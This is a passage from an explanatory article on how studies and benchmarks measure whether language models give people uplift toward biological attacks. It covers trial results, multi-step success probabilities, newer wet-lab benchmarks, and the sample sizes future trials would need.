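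One review examined four studies in which people used language models to plan or research an attack. One study reported that chatbots could make pandemic agents widely accessible, but it did not compare them with the internet. RAND and OpenAI made that comparison and found no significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but did not give enough detail to judge the result. Three of the four studies involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so they were less independent than they seemed.

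Peppin and colleagues were right that the evidence was thin and that nobody had tested the later stages. They were less justified in taking the lack of significant results as a sign that models did not meaningfully raise the risk, because these studies could detect only very large effects, as OpenAI had admitted about its own. The models were also old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.

Their main recommendation, to study the whole chain of steps and not just a model's knowledge, has held up better. Olvera shows why in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. If a project has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is below 1%. Help with a few steps still leaves the overall chance low.

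The same arithmetic can also support more concern. If a model raises three of the seven steps from 50% to 80%, the chance of completing the project rises from 0.8% to 3.2%, which is still small but four times as high. Repeated attempts raise the chance even more. Someone who gets two independent tries at every step, with no help at all, completes the project about 13% of the time. A model that helps people notice a failed step early, and try again before they run out of time or materials, could therefore be more dangerous than its effect on any single step suggests. The trial's step-by-step results show modest help of roughly this kind.

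Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about skilled attackers than about novices. A trained scientist is better at spotting a model's mistakes and already has some of the manual skill that the trial's participants lacked. Neither the trial nor developers' thresholds for novices cover how much a model would help such a person.

### Newer tests and the missing trial

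Test designers have started to make their tests more like laboratory work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) asks models to plan DNA assembly and checks the plans in a simulator, which stops at the first mistake that would block the work. It acknowledges that the simulator cannot capture every variation in materials and handling, and that the study has not measured whether the plans improve real experiments. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older benchmarks use images selected for scientific papers, and so may miss the ambiguous results that scientists see every day.

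Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found a similar gap among working scientists, who use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. This is only indirect evidence about novices, because it concerns professionals doing legitimate work.

No larger laboratory trial, and none with novices using 2026 models, seems to have reported results by early November 2026. The British government has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab that may have the money for one. The lab has £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of its two purposes is to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

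A repeat of the study by Hong and colleagues would have to be much bigger or measure something else. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as in the original. Recording how far each person gets, setting easier tasks, or running a longer trial would provide more information from fewer people. Ho and Berg suggested running laboratory studies at regular intervals, such as every six months, instead of for every model.

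Even that schedule would be slow for open-weight releases. The trial began in late June 2025, and its results came out almost eight months later, in mid-February 2026. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best hosted models. If that is right, people may already be able to download equally capable models by the time the results of a trial of the best hosted models come out.
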